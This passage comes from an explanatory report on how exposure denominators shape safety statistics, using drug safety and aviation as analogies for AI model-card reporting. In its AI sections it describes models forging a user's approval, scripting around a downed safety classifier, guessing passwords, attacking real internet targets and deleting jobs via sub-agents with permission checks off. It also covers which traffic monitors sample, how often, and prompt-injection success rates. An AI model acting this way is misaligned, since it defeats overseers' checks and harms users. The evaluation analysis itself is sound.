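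CDC's advisers saw these specific rates and continued to recommend the vaccines for everyone aged 12 and over. They estimated that a million second doses for males aged 12 to 29 would cause 39 to 47 cases of myocarditis and prevent 560 hospital admissions and six deaths from Covid-19. FDA added a warning, and the rates later led to narrower changes. In October 2021, Sweden stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to people born in 1991 or later, and Finland stopped giving it to men under 30. In February 2022, CDC advised that an eight-week gap between doses might be best for some people, especially males aged 12 to 39.

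The US labels approved in June 2025 for mRNA COVID-19 vaccines report about 8 cases of myocarditis or pericarditis per million doses of the 2023–2024 vaccines among people aged six months to 64 years, and about 27 per million among males aged 12 to 24. Readers can see both the overall risk and the risk in the group where it is highest.

### Natalizumab and a brain infection

Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis. It can let the JC virus, which is common and usually harmless, cause progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that often kills or disables. The manufacturers withdrew the drug in February 2005 after the first cases. A review of about 3,100 people treated in trials found three cases, roughly 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months. The FDA allowed the drug back in 2006 on condition that every US patient joined a monitoring programme.

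By February 2012 there were 212 confirmed cases among about 99,600 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year, Bloomgren and colleagues split the risk by whether patients had antibodies to the virus, how long they had taken natalizumab, and whether they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system.

| Patients | Cases per 1,000, months 1–24 | Cases per 1,000, months 25–48 |
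|---|---|---|
| Antibodies, no earlier immunosuppressants | 0.56 | 4.6 |
| Antibodies and earlier immunosuppressants | 1.6 | 11.1 |

For patients without antibodies, the estimate was 0.09 per 1,000 or less, so the highest risk was more than 100 times the lowest. The pooled rate of 2.1 per 1,000 was far from both. A patient who had received one infusion also counted as much in the denominator as one who had taken the drug for four years, so a surge of new patients would have lowered the pooled rate and made natalizumab look safer.

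In January 2012, the FDA added antibody status to the label as a risk factor and authorised a blood test for it, but set no universal cut-off. A patient without antibodies could start treatment with little risk of PML, while one in the highest-risk group had good reason to consider another drug after two years. If regulators had known only the pooled rate, they would have had to either expose the second patient to a 1 in 90 risk or deny the drug to the first.

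Although the data covered 99,600 patients, the evidence for the lowest rate came from only 54 people with PML who had given blood before they fell ill. All 54 had antibodies to the virus. By the rule of three, up to about 6% of PML cases could still occur in people who test negative. Patients can also catch the virus during treatment, so doctors have to repeat the test.

### What carries over to AI models

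Evaluators of AI agents could adopt the distinction between dropouts and competing events almost unchanged. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 eight-hour runs, and 50 of them end after four hours without a failure. In 10 of the remaining 50, the agent deletes an important file. If the shortened runs ended because the evaluator ran out of money, the estimated failure rate for an eight-hour run is 20%. If a safety monitor stopped them, and the same monitor will operate after release, the rate is 10%. If a report gives only "10 failures in 100 runs", the committee can't tell which rate applies.

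AI incident databases could also use disproportionality analysis, for example to check whether data loss makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one agent. Publicity would distort these results too, probably more than it does for drugs, since a few models get most of the press coverage.

AI developers have a large advantage over drug regulators because their servers record each conversation, whereas the FDA has to estimate how many people took a drug. Developers can therefore sample ordinary use and look for failures that nobody reported, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. For AI models in public use, the developer often has the denominator, but outsiders can't see it.

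The main disadvantage is that models change. Natalizumab's formula was the same in 2012 as in 2006, so six years of cases could be combined into a reliable table. OpenAI's replay study covered four successive models in about eight months. Cases of a harm that appeared only after two years of use, as most PML did, would be spread over several versions, and combining them would assume that the versions were equally risky. Evaluators can reuse the list of pathways for each new version, but they have to measure the rates again.

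Unlike medicines, AI models also face deliberate attackers. Publishing the PML rates helped doctors avoid the riskiest treatments and had no effect on the virus. If a developer published the attack success rate for every pathway, attackers would know which one to choose. The release committee needs those rates before launch, but the developer may have good reason to fix the weakest pathway before sharing the rates with anyone else.

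## How aviation chooses denominators

Airlines record every departure, whereas drug regulators usually have to estimate how many people took a medicine. Even so, aviation has never settled on one denominator. *Measure for Measure* (Barnett, 2007) found nine measures of airline safety in recent use, with denominators that included departures, flight hours, passenger-miles, passengers carried and a country's population.

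### Flights, hours, miles and boardings

Most of the danger in a flight is near the beginning and the end. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers 31 fatal accidents from 2016 to 2025. Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing make up about 6% of a 90-minute flight but accounted for 70% of these accidents, while cruising makes up 57% of the flight and accounted for 10%.

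The extra part of a longer flight is mostly cruising, which adds miles and hours but little risk. Barnett estimates that flying from Montreal to Vancouver with stops in Toronto and Calgary is about three times as risky as flying nonstop, although the distance is nearly the same. The 15 US domestic jet flights that had fatal accidents between 1987 and 2006 averaged 626 miles, compared with about 750 for all US domestic jet flights. If risk grew with distance, the flights that had fatal accidents should have been longer than average. Boeing similarly uses departures as its denominator because accidents correlate more strongly with departures than with hours, passenger-miles or the number of aircraft in service.

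The choice can reverse a comparison between two airlines. In this invented example, nobody survives any of the crashes.

| | Short-haul airline | Long-haul airline |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 20 million | 5 million |
| Average flight | 1 hour, 400 miles | 8 hours, 4,000 miles |
| Passengers per flight | 100 | 300 |
| Fatal crashes | 4 | 2 |
| Crashes per million flights | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Deaths per million boardings | 0.2 | 0.4 |
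| Crashes per million flight hours | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per billion passenger-miles | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The short-haul airline is twice as safe per flight or per boarding, but the long-haul airline is four times as safe per hour and five times as safe per mile. With so few crashes, all of these differences are uncertain. If both airlines flew the same 400-mile route, a passenger should prefer the short-haul one. But a passenger travelling 4,000 miles would need ten short-haul flights, with a total risk of 2 in a million, compared with 0.4 in a million for one long-haul flight.

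| Denominator | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | How likely is a flight to have an accident? | A plane with 20 passengers counts as much as one with 400 |
| Flight hours | How often will equipment fail while it is running? | Long flights look safer |
| Passenger-miles | How does flying compare with driving, across all trips? | It understates the risk of a short flight |
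| Boardings | How likely is a passenger to die on one flight? | One crash of a full jet can dominate the result |
| Residents | How much does flying add to a country's deaths? | People who never fly are in the denominator |

### The rates for 2025

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN's aviation agency, and the International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents airlines. ICAO, IATA and Boeing all publish rates per million flights. The table combines figures from ICAO, IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) and Boeing's summary. IATA's fatal rate and both of Boeing's rates come from dividing the published counts.

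| Source | Flights covered | Accidents per million flights | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled commercial flights, aircraft over 5,700 kg | 2.2 | 0.11 |
| IATA | Commercial flights including cargo and charter, aircraft of at least 5,700 kg | 1.32 | 0.21 |
| Boeing | Commercial jets over 27,216 kg, except those built in China or the former Soviet Union | 1.09 | 0.09 |

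ICAO's overall accident rate is higher than IATA's partly because ICAO counts events that cause serious injuries, while IATA requires a death or major damage. ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while IATA's rose from 7 to 8. IATA's eight include two cargo crashes, in Louisville and Hong Kong, that Boeing classes as charter flights. ICAO presumably leaves them out because its count covers scheduled flights.

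Boeing's figures for 2025 leave out the year's worst crash, in which an Air India Boeing 787 crashed after take-off from Ahmedabad in June, killing 241 people on board and 19 on the ground. Boeing excludes accidents whose cause investigators have yet to classify, so it reports 67 deaths on board for 2025 instead of 308, and no hull losses at all for the 787. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also leaves the crash out. Boeing discloses the exclusion and follows a written rule, but the delay can be long, and Boeing has only now added an EgyptAir crash from 2016.

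The choice between flights and passengers also changes the trend. ICAO's fatal accident rate fell by 60% in 2025, while deaths per billion passengers rose from 65 to 78. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the Air India crash accounted for 260 of the 387 deaths. Without it, the figure would have been about 26 per billion. The 260 include people on the ground, who are not counted in the denominator. Whether 2025 looks like progress depends on whether an authority is asking if airlines were preventing crashes or how many passengers died. Because one crash can change a year's rate this much, IATA also reports five-year averages and Airbus ten-year ones.

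### What the pooled rates hide

IATA's overall rate of 1.32 accidents per million flights combines a rate of 1.03 for jets with 4.08 for turboprops, which make fewer than a tenth of the flights. It also combines regional rates, including 0.16 for airlines based in North Asia and 7.86 for those based in Africa.

These divisions overlap. IATA's member airlines had 0.72 accidents per million flights and other airlines had 3.09, but the non-members fly more turboprops. The published rates and counts imply the following split:

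| | Members | Non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.70 | about 2.2 |
| Turboprops | 1.08 | about 7 |
| Share of flights by turboprop | about 6% | about 19% |
| All aircraft | 0.72 | 3.09 |

With the members' mix of aircraft, the non-members' rate would be about 2.5. The mix explains only a quarter of the gap, and members have lower rates with both types of aircraft. That doesn't show that joining IATA makes an airline safer, since members may already have been better run or based in richer countries.

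Boeing also divides accidents by type of operation. From 2016 to 2025, scheduled passenger flights had 24 fatal accidents, charter passenger flights had one and cargo flights had six. Boeing doesn't give the number of departures for each type, so nobody can tell from its table whether charter flights are safer. The table shows that cargo accidents killed 16 people on board and 48 outside the aircraft, so a rate per boarding would miss most of those deaths.

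None of these sources covers private flying. In the early 2020s, US general aviation, which is mostly private and business flying, had about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours. Boeing's three fatal accidents in 78.3 million hours equal about 0.004 per 100,000. Counting by hour rather than by flight exaggerates the difference, because the average jet flight lasts 2.4 hours and many private flights are shorter, but that explains only a small part of it. A pooled rate for all flying would be a poor estimate of the risk to either airline passengers or private pilots.

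Dividing accidents by category separates common mishaps from deadly ones. In 2025, IATA counted nine tail strikes, in which the tail hits the runway, and nobody died. It also counted one controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground, and 48 people on board died. Together, the tail strikes count nine times as much as that crash in the overall accident rate, so the rate can move in the opposite direction from the danger to passengers. Barnett found that accidents to US domestic jets more than doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while accidents that killed over half the passengers fell by a factor of eight.

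Categories also help engineers see which changes worked. Airbus reports that fatal flights into terrain were 87% less frequent in the generation of jets that introduced better navigation displays and terrain warnings. Loss of control in flight was 91% less frequent in the next generation, which has computers that stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Airbus credits the technology, but its own aircraft make 79% of the newest generation's flights, and airlines that can afford new jets may also train their crews better. Even so, the falls in these categories are better evidence for the technology than a fall in the overall rate would be.

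### Barnett's death risk per boarding

For decades Barnett preferred a measure called death risk per flight, the chance that someone who picked a flight at random would die on it. It is the sum of the shares of passengers killed in each crash, divided by the number of flights. If 10 million flights included one crash that killed everyone on board and another that killed 10%, the risk would be 1.1 in 10 million. The advantage is that a crash that kills everyone counts the same whether the plane was full or a third full, and a crash counts for less when the crew saves most of the passengers.

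Risk per flight is a flawed measure of passenger risk because it counts all flights equally, even though large planes carry more passengers. Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, calculated that planes with fatal accidents between 2008 and 2017 had carried an average of 62 passengers, compared with 102 for all flights. Risk per flight therefore overstated the risk to a typical passenger, so Barnett switched to passengers killed divided by passengers carried.

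| Countries, 2008–2017 | Death risk per flight | Death risk per boarding |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 1 in 24.3 million | 1 in 33.2 million |
| Intermediate | 1 in 4.8 million | 1 in 7.4 million |
| Higher risk | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |

The boarding measure is better for telling passengers their risk, but the older measure still seems better for judging an airline. An airline shouldn't look safer just because its plane was half empty when it crashed.

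Barnett drew these groups partly after seeing the results. China had started in the middle group, but its risk was 1 in 79.6 million per boarding, so Barnett moved it to the safest group along with Eastern Europe. This made risk more uniform within each group but widened the gap between groups. The gap between the top two groups later closed. MIT's *Study* (2024) reports that both had a risk of about 1 in 80 million in 2018–2022, while the third group's was 36.5 times that of the first. The worldwide figure was 1 in 13.7 million, which is far from the risk in any of the three.

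*World Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2015) compared airlines from rich countries with other airlines on flights between rich countries and the rest of the world from 2000 to 2014. The death risk per flight was 1 in 2 million on rich countries' airlines and 1 in 2.5 million on the others, so a passenger would have gained nothing by avoiding the others. The large difference between the two groups of countries came from other routes.

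### Concorde

The supersonic airliner Concorde entered service in 1976 and had no fatal accidents until July 25, 2000, when one crashed after taking off from Paris, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Concorde had made only about 85,000 flights, so this one crash raised its fatal accident rate from zero, the lowest of any airliner in service, to about 12 per million flights, one of the highest. Boeing's figure for all large jets since 1959 is 0.52 fatal hull losses per million flights.

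The aircraft was no safer the day before the crash than the day after, and its earlier fatal accident rate of zero had always been weak evidence of safety. An airliner ten times as dangerous as the average would have had a 64% chance of making 85,000 flights, about as many as the world's large jets now make in a day, without a fatal accident. The rate after the crash was also very uncertain.

Tyre failures were a better guide because there were more of them. French investigators counted 57 on Concorde before the crash, or about one in every 1,500 flights, and six had led to punctured fuel tanks. In the Paris crash, a tyre burst and the debris caused a tank to rupture. British and French authorities withdrew Concorde's certificate in August 2000 and allowed it to fly again in 2001, after engineers had lined the tanks and fitted stronger tyres. The decision depended on how the crash had happened,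 and neither zero nor 12 per million would have told them what to fix. (Boeing now pools Concorde with other retired jets, at 3.04 fatal hull losses per million departures, so readers can no longer see its rate.)

### Average risk in design certification

Before an airliner enters service, its manufacturer must show that dangerous system failures will be rare enough. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits for failures with worse effects. It describes these limits in words in its regulations and gives approximate numbers in its guidance.

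| Worst effect | Required likelihood | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major, such as a large increase in the crew's workload | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, such as serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, usually many deaths and the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion limit comes from a rough calculation. When regulators developed the standard, serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them. Because each condition has its own limit, a manufacturer can't offset a dangerous rudder with very safe brakes.

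These limits apply to an average. Engineers predict how many times a failure will happen over the lives of all aircraft of the type, then divide by their total flight hours. Hours make sense because many parts wear out or fail with running time. But a low average can still include a few very dangerous flights. For example, a system may have a main part and a backup, and losing both would be catastrophic. The backup can fail without anyone noticing, which engineers call a latent failure, and every flight until the next inspection then depends on the main part alone.

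| | Design 1 | Design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per hour that the main part fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance per hour that the backup fails | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Hours between inspections of the backup | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that the backup has failed by the next inspection | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 250 |
| Average chance that the backup is already broken | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |
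| Average catastrophic risk per hour | 0.5 in a billion | 0.2 in a billion |
| Catastrophic risk per hour with a broken backup | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The average risk per hour is the chance that the backup is already broken multiplied by the chance that the main part then fails. For Design 1, that is 1 in 200,000 times 1 in 10,000, or 0.5 in a billion. Both designs meet the limit of one in a billion. But if the backup on a Design 1 aircraft is broken and nobody aboard knows, passengers on a ten-hour flight have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Their risk per hour is 200,000 times the average.

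### The FAA's limits on specific risk

Engineers call the risk on a flight that already has a latent failure its specific risk. The FAA's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024), in effect since that September, limits both average and specific risk in new designs. The FAA said accidents and incidents had happened partly because earlier standards did too little to control latent failures.

When two failures together could be catastrophic and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show that adding further protection is impractical. It must also show that, once the hidden failure has happened, the remaining risk of catastrophe is remote (about 1 in 100,000 per hour), and that the combined probability of the hidden failures is no more than 1 in 1,000.

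Design 1 fails the limit on remaining risk by a factor of ten. More frequent inspections wouldn't help, because they make broken backups rarer but no less dangerous. The manufacturer could install a more reliable main part, or a warning light that shows when the backup has failed. Design 2 meets that limit but fails the 1 in 1,000 limit, because the chance of a broken backup reaches 1 in 250 before each inspection. Inspecting the backup every 500 hours would be enough.

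The FAA first proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant hidden (or "latent") failure unless the manufacturer showed that this was impractical. The avionics company Garmin objected that this would be burdensome even where a catastrophe required three, four or five failures at once. The FAA agreed and kept the limit only for pairs of failures. Manufacturers must eliminate other hidden failures where practical and otherwise keep them from lasting long. They can skip this step if the design would still meet the ordinary limits with the hidden failure already present.

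The FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however low its estimated probability.

### What carries over to AI models

Evaluators could choose an exposure unit as Boeing did, by checking whether failures increase with it. Suppose Model A's 25 desktop failures all happened when it submitted a form or deleted something, which it did once in each of its 500 desktop tasks. If each task took 20 responses, the failure rate per response would be 0.25%. If a new version took 40 responses to do the same work and had the same 25 failures, its rate would be 0.125%. It would look safer only because it took more responses, just as an airline can look safer because it flies longer routes. The failure rate per submission or deletion would be 5% for both versions.

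Specific risk matters for AI models because their safeguards can also fail unnoticed. Suppose a monitor stops 98% of Model A's desktop failures, cutting the rate from 5% to 0.1%, but is silently offline for 1% of tasks. The average rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%, well within the committee's 1% limit. Customers who use the agent during an outage still face a 5% failure rate. The committee could set one limit on how long the monitor can be offline unnoticed and another on the failure rate without it. It would then need test results with the monitor switched off, which is equivalent to assuming the hidden failure has already happened.

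The one-in-a-billion calculation is much harder to copy. Nobody tests an airliner for a billion hours, so engineers measure how often individual parts fail and multiply the probabilities. This works only if the failures are independent or the calculation allows for common causes. Two AI monitors that each miss 1% of attacks would both miss 1 in 10,000 if their misses were independent, but 1 in 100 if they were built on similar models and missed the same attacks. Evaluators have to test the monitors together to find out how many attacks get past both.

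AI also lacks aviation's shared exposure data. Boeing gets departure counts for other manufacturers' aircraft from the data company Cirium, and IATA uses another company, OAG, so an airline's critics can work with much the same denominator as the airline. No outside company counts the tasks that AI agents carry out, and developers have no common definition of a task. Private flying is a closer comparison to AI because nobody records every private flight. The FAA surveys a sample of aircraft owners each year and estimates the total hours. This estimate is less reliable than a count of airline departures, but it is good enough to show that private flying is far more dangerous than flying with an airline.

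## What model cards report now

Boeing and IATA each define an accident in writing and apply that definition to every airline they cover. AI developers choose their own exposure units, and a single model card can use half a dozen. Anthropic's model card of September 1, 2026 covers two versions of one model. Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users, has fewer of them.

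The table shows how the card reports some of its main safety figures. The last row comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. The last column shows how much of each result the summary includes, which may be all that a board member reads.

| Figure | Exposure unit | How the developer chose cases | Split in the body | Margin of error | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked around a restriction: under 0.01% | Completion | Internal traffic, with staff use and evaluations together | By behaviour | Upper limit only | One limit for all behaviours |
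| Guessed passwords at a login screen: 100% | Test run | Tasks with a login screen and no password | By severity | None stated | Absent |
| Refused malicious coding requests: 90.3% | Run (61 prompts, ten runs each) | Prompts that break the usage policy | Malicious and permitted requests | None | "Comparable" to recent models |
| Refused malicious computer tasks: 85.7% | Task (112) | Tasks in three areas of risk | None | None | "Comparable" to recent models |
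| Answered harmful election requests safely: 99.67% | Prompt (300) | Modelled on patterns in real use | By product | ±0.66 points | Absent |
| Answered bias questions correctly: 89.9% and 100% | Question | Standard public benchmark | By whether the question gives enough information | None | No figure |
| Hijacked on Gray Swan's benchmark: 1.0% | Up to 15 attempts by one attacker | Attacks that worked on several models | By surface | None stated | Rank only |
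| Hijacked while coding: 9.26% | Attempt, and also scenario | 40 scenarios on which the attacker had trained | By safeguard and by answering model | None | Absent |
| OpenAI: serious flags about half the previous model's | Task | Internal coding tasks | By severity | "Roughly" | Ratio and number of tasks |

The card usually states the number of cases in each test and the model version tested. For several tests, it reports results separately for harmful and harmless requests, so a reader can check that the model hasn't become safer by refusing everything.

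The card is weakest on margins of error. Many of its tables mark the best score in bold, with a caption warning that the marking ignores the margin of error, and most of those tables give no margin. The election test results include a margin only for models that made a mistake. Mythos 5.1, used without a system prompt, answered one of 300 harmful requests badly, and its score of 99.67% has a margin of 0.66 points. Opus 5 answered all 300 safely, and its score of 100% has no margin. The usual formula gives a margin of zero when there are no failures, but by the rule of three, 300 prompts without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

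The card rightly separates bias results by whether the questions contain enough information to answer, but it pools results across age, race, disability and the benchmark's other attributes. A drop on questions about physical appearance, like the one Paraschou and colleagues found in three small models, wouldn't show.

### What the summary leaves out

The summary accurately reports that this is Anthropic's most robust model to date on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. It omits the adaptive coding test, in which attacks succeeded more than three times as often against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5. The body attributes that result, probably correctly, to the fallback to an older model, but people who read only the summary won't learn of the result.

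The statement about refusals also covers a difference. Anthropic summarises refusals of malicious coding and computer-use requests together, as comparable to those of recent Claude models. In coding, Mythos 5.1 refused more often than Opus 5 (90.3% against 83.6%). In computer use, it refused 85.7% of tasks and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. Counted as failures, that is 16 of 112 tasks against an average of 7, more than twice as many. The body states plainly that the result was below Opus 5. (Nine tasks is a small gap, and some of it could be luck.)

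The card doesn't report the share of malicious coding prompts that eventually work for someone willing to ask ten times. Each of the 61 prompts was run ten times, and Mythos 5.1 failed to refuse in about 59 of the 610 runs. Those 59 failures could come from six prompts that nearly always worked or from 59 prompts that each worked once, so the share could be anywhere between 10% and 97%. Anthropic reports this kind of rate for prompt injection, so it evidently considers it useful.

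The summary also includes unfavourable results. It reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models, was slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, and was less honest under pressure. Before publication, Anthropic also had an earlier model, Mythos 5, compare a draft of the alignment section with internal discussions. The review found the figures it checked accurate, but had reservations about what the draft included and left out. For instance, the list of blind spots didn't mention that certain rare but serious behaviours were thinly covered. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are so rare that no feasible number of tests could measure them. A review by the developer's own model is only weakly independent, but publishing the criticism was useful.

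### "Less than 0.01% of monitored completions"

Anthropic's figure for how often Fable 5.1 got around restrictions comes from monitoring its models inside the company. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. In another, when the safety classifier went down, a near-final version wrote a script that would run any command during future outages, then saved the method for reuse. Another safeguard blocked several of the attempts described, so the figure includes attempts as well as successes.

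An agent produces a completion each time it looks at the result of its last action and decides what to do next, so one task can take dozens or hundreds of completions. A release committee will usually want to know about tasks rather than completions, and about ordinary work, but the monitored completions include evaluation transcripts as well as staff use. The table shows the highest share of staff tasks that could have involved a workaround, for different task lengths and mixes of traffic.

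| Completions per task | All completions from staff | Half from staff | A tenth from staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 40 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 4% |
| 200 | 2% | 4% | 20% |

Each entry is 0.01% multiplied by the number of completions per task and divided by the staff share. These are upper bounds, and the true values could be far lower, because they assume that every workaround happened in a different task and that none happened in an evaluation. If a typical workaround took five completions, the share of tasks would be a fifth as high. Evaluations often put a model under pressure on purpose, so most of the workarounds may have happened there, and the rate among staff may be below 0.01%. The published figure is consistent with workarounds happening mostly in staff use or mostly in evaluations, and a separate row for each would show which is the case.

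"Monitored" matters as much as "completions". The card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for a description of the monitoring. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on that document from ai.rud.is, says the company monitors different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored | What the monitor reads |
|---|---|---|
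| Completions with extended thinking from common agent software | All | Completion only |
| Completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | 5% | Completion only |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | Prompt and completion |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Prompt and completion |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Prompt and completion |

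Full coverage of the most common agent software is a strength, but dividing all flagged completions by all monitored ones gives too much weight to the groups sampled most heavily. Suppose staff generate 8 million completions through common agent software, with a workaround in 1 of every 100,000, and another 2 million through other tools, with a workaround in 1 of every 100. The monitor reads all of the first group and finds 80 workarounds, then reads 4,000 of the second group and finds 40. The combined rate is 120 in about 8 million monitored completions, or 0.0015%. The true rate across all 10 million is 0.2%, more than 100 times as high. Anthropic could correct for this by counting each flagged completion from the second group 500 times.

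The numbers in that example are invented, but real incidents raise the same concern. ai.rud.is notes that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's recent change in its risk rating all happened on the surface sampled at 0.2%. If the monitor samples completions independently at that rate, there is about a 10% chance that it reads at least one completion from an incident that takes 50.

The numerator also depends on what the monitor reads. A monitor that reads only the completion can't compare a quotation with what the user wrote, so it might miss an approval the model invented unless the model's reasoning revealed it.

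Some behaviour is counted in neither the numerator nor the denominator. ai.rud.is describes a case in which Anthropic did not log or monitor an employee's use of the model. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks disabled, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

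### How often the model met an obstacle

Most completions contain no restriction to get around. If Fable 5.1 ran into a block once in every 1,000 completions and tried to work around one in 1 of every 10,000, it would have tried to get past a tenth of the blocks. For a committee worried about how the model treats limits, the number of blocks is the better denominator.

The same card contains a test built that way. During training, Anthropic noticed that some computer-use exercises opened on a login screen, gave the model no password, and rewarded guessing. Its researchers then wrote a separate test with the same obstacle. All the Claude models tested, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login details in 100% of runs, and Mythos 5.1 tried something more serious in about 20%.

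The 100% is the share of runs in which the model guessed credentials when a login screen blocked its task, while the 0.01% is a share of all monitored outputs, nearly all of them routine, so the two figures don't conflict. The login test is artificial, since it gives the model no legitimate way to finish, and guessing "admin" is much less serious than forging someone's consent. Still, the test is better evidence of what happens when a restriction gets in the way. Anthropic audited its computer-use exercises, found that about half of them either rewarded hacking or left an opening for it, and removed those from future training until it can improve them. The executive summary includes the 0.01% but not the login test.

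An outside test gives another conditional rate. ai.rud.is reports that the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July with several models, with safeguards off and internet access on. In ten of the runs (8%), a model took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. A fair comparison of the two models needs the number of runs each one had and the number in which it took such action, because a single run could account for many of the 17.

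### Prompt injection by surface

Anthropic's reporting on the Gray Swan benchmark is a much better example because it breaks down Fable 5.1's overall rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts by surface: 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools.

These rates can average 1.0% only if computer use has about a fifth of the weight. A company whose agents spent half their time on computer use and split the rest evenly among the other tools would have a rate of about 2.1% at the same level of attack. A company that used only the other tools would have a rate close to zero. An attacker who could choose the surface would pick computer use, where the rate is 4.1%. The card rightly puts the figures for all these cases in the same paragraph.

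The split does rest on very little. Across 7,124 runs, only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, most of them in computer use. The 4.1% could easily be half or twice as high in a repeat of the test. That computer use is the weakest surface is more secure, since five successes scattered at random would rarely fall mostly in a fifth of the runs. (If they all came from one badly protected scenario, even that would be less certain.)

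Comparisons with other developers' models need more care. The strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2%, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan didn't test Qwen 3.8 on computer use, so Qwen's overall rate omits the surface where Fable 5.1 did worst. Without computer use, Fable 5.1 would score no more than 0.3%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested rivals through their public services, which may include safeguards, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to prompt injection. Both differences would make Claude's lead look smaller than it is.

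Anthropic reports results on Gray Swan's benchmark only for models that weren't targets in the competitions where Gray Swan collected the attacks. Targeted models tend to do badly on the benchmark because the attacks suit them. If Anthropic included them, a new model could look safer than an old one simply because nobody had yet written attacks for it.

### Results with and without safeguards

The injection tests also measure the effect of an extra safeguard that looks for hidden instructions in whatever a tool returns. The table gives the share of attempts by Gray Swan's stronger coding attacker that succeeded, with each model using extended thinking.

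| Model | Without the extra safeguard | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 19% |

Sonnet 5 is the most robust model without the safeguard, and Fable 5.1 is the most robust with it. Someone choosing a product in which the safeguard always runs should use the second column. A company building its own agent without the safeguard should use the first, and would find a different model most robust.

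A reviewer also can't assume that a safeguard will have the same effect on different models. The safeguard cut Opus 5's rate by 80%. The same reduction would have brought Sonnet 5's rate down to about 4%, but the measured rate was four times that, possibly because the attacks that still work on Sonnet 5 are subtle ones that the safeguard also misses.

"Without safeguards" means different things in different parts of the card. In the coding test, the classifier that diverts some requests to an older model was still running. In the tests of malicious requests, Anthropic turned off all its additional production safeguards, so the refusal rates describe the model alone. In the browser test, Anthropic notes that the version without safeguards isn't a real product, because the product always runs at least one. Each description is clear where it appears, but a reader who copied the three figures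 into one slide would be comparing three different setups.

The browser test has the most reassuring result. With Anthropic's strongest protection, called auto mode, no attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded in any of the 110 environments, each of which had ten attempts. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.3% if all 1,100 attempts were independent, and at 2.7% if attempts in the same environment always ended the same way. Without protection, 2.64% of attempts succeeded, so the result depends heavily on auto mode working.

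Safeguards sometimes stop working for long periods, during which a failure rate measured with safeguards does not describe the system in use. ai.rud.is reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biology were off for all traffic from the outside firms that supply it with human feedback, about 133 million exchanges involving some 50,000 people. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so a count of flags for those eleven months would have been zero. A later review of the transcripts Anthropic had kept flagged 62 that were not from red-teaming and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

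A safeguard occasionally makes a measured failure rate worse. In Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks to older models scored slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the older models may be less able to help with anything dangerous. The fallbacks would therefore raise a count of inappropriate answers but might reduce the harm those answers could do.

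### GPT-6 Astra and 54,000 coding tasks

OpenAI's main figure for Astra's behaviour as an agent has a larger and more natural denominator than most. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks come from real work, a committee can picture a coding task, and counting only the more serious flags keeps trivial ones from dominating the comparison.

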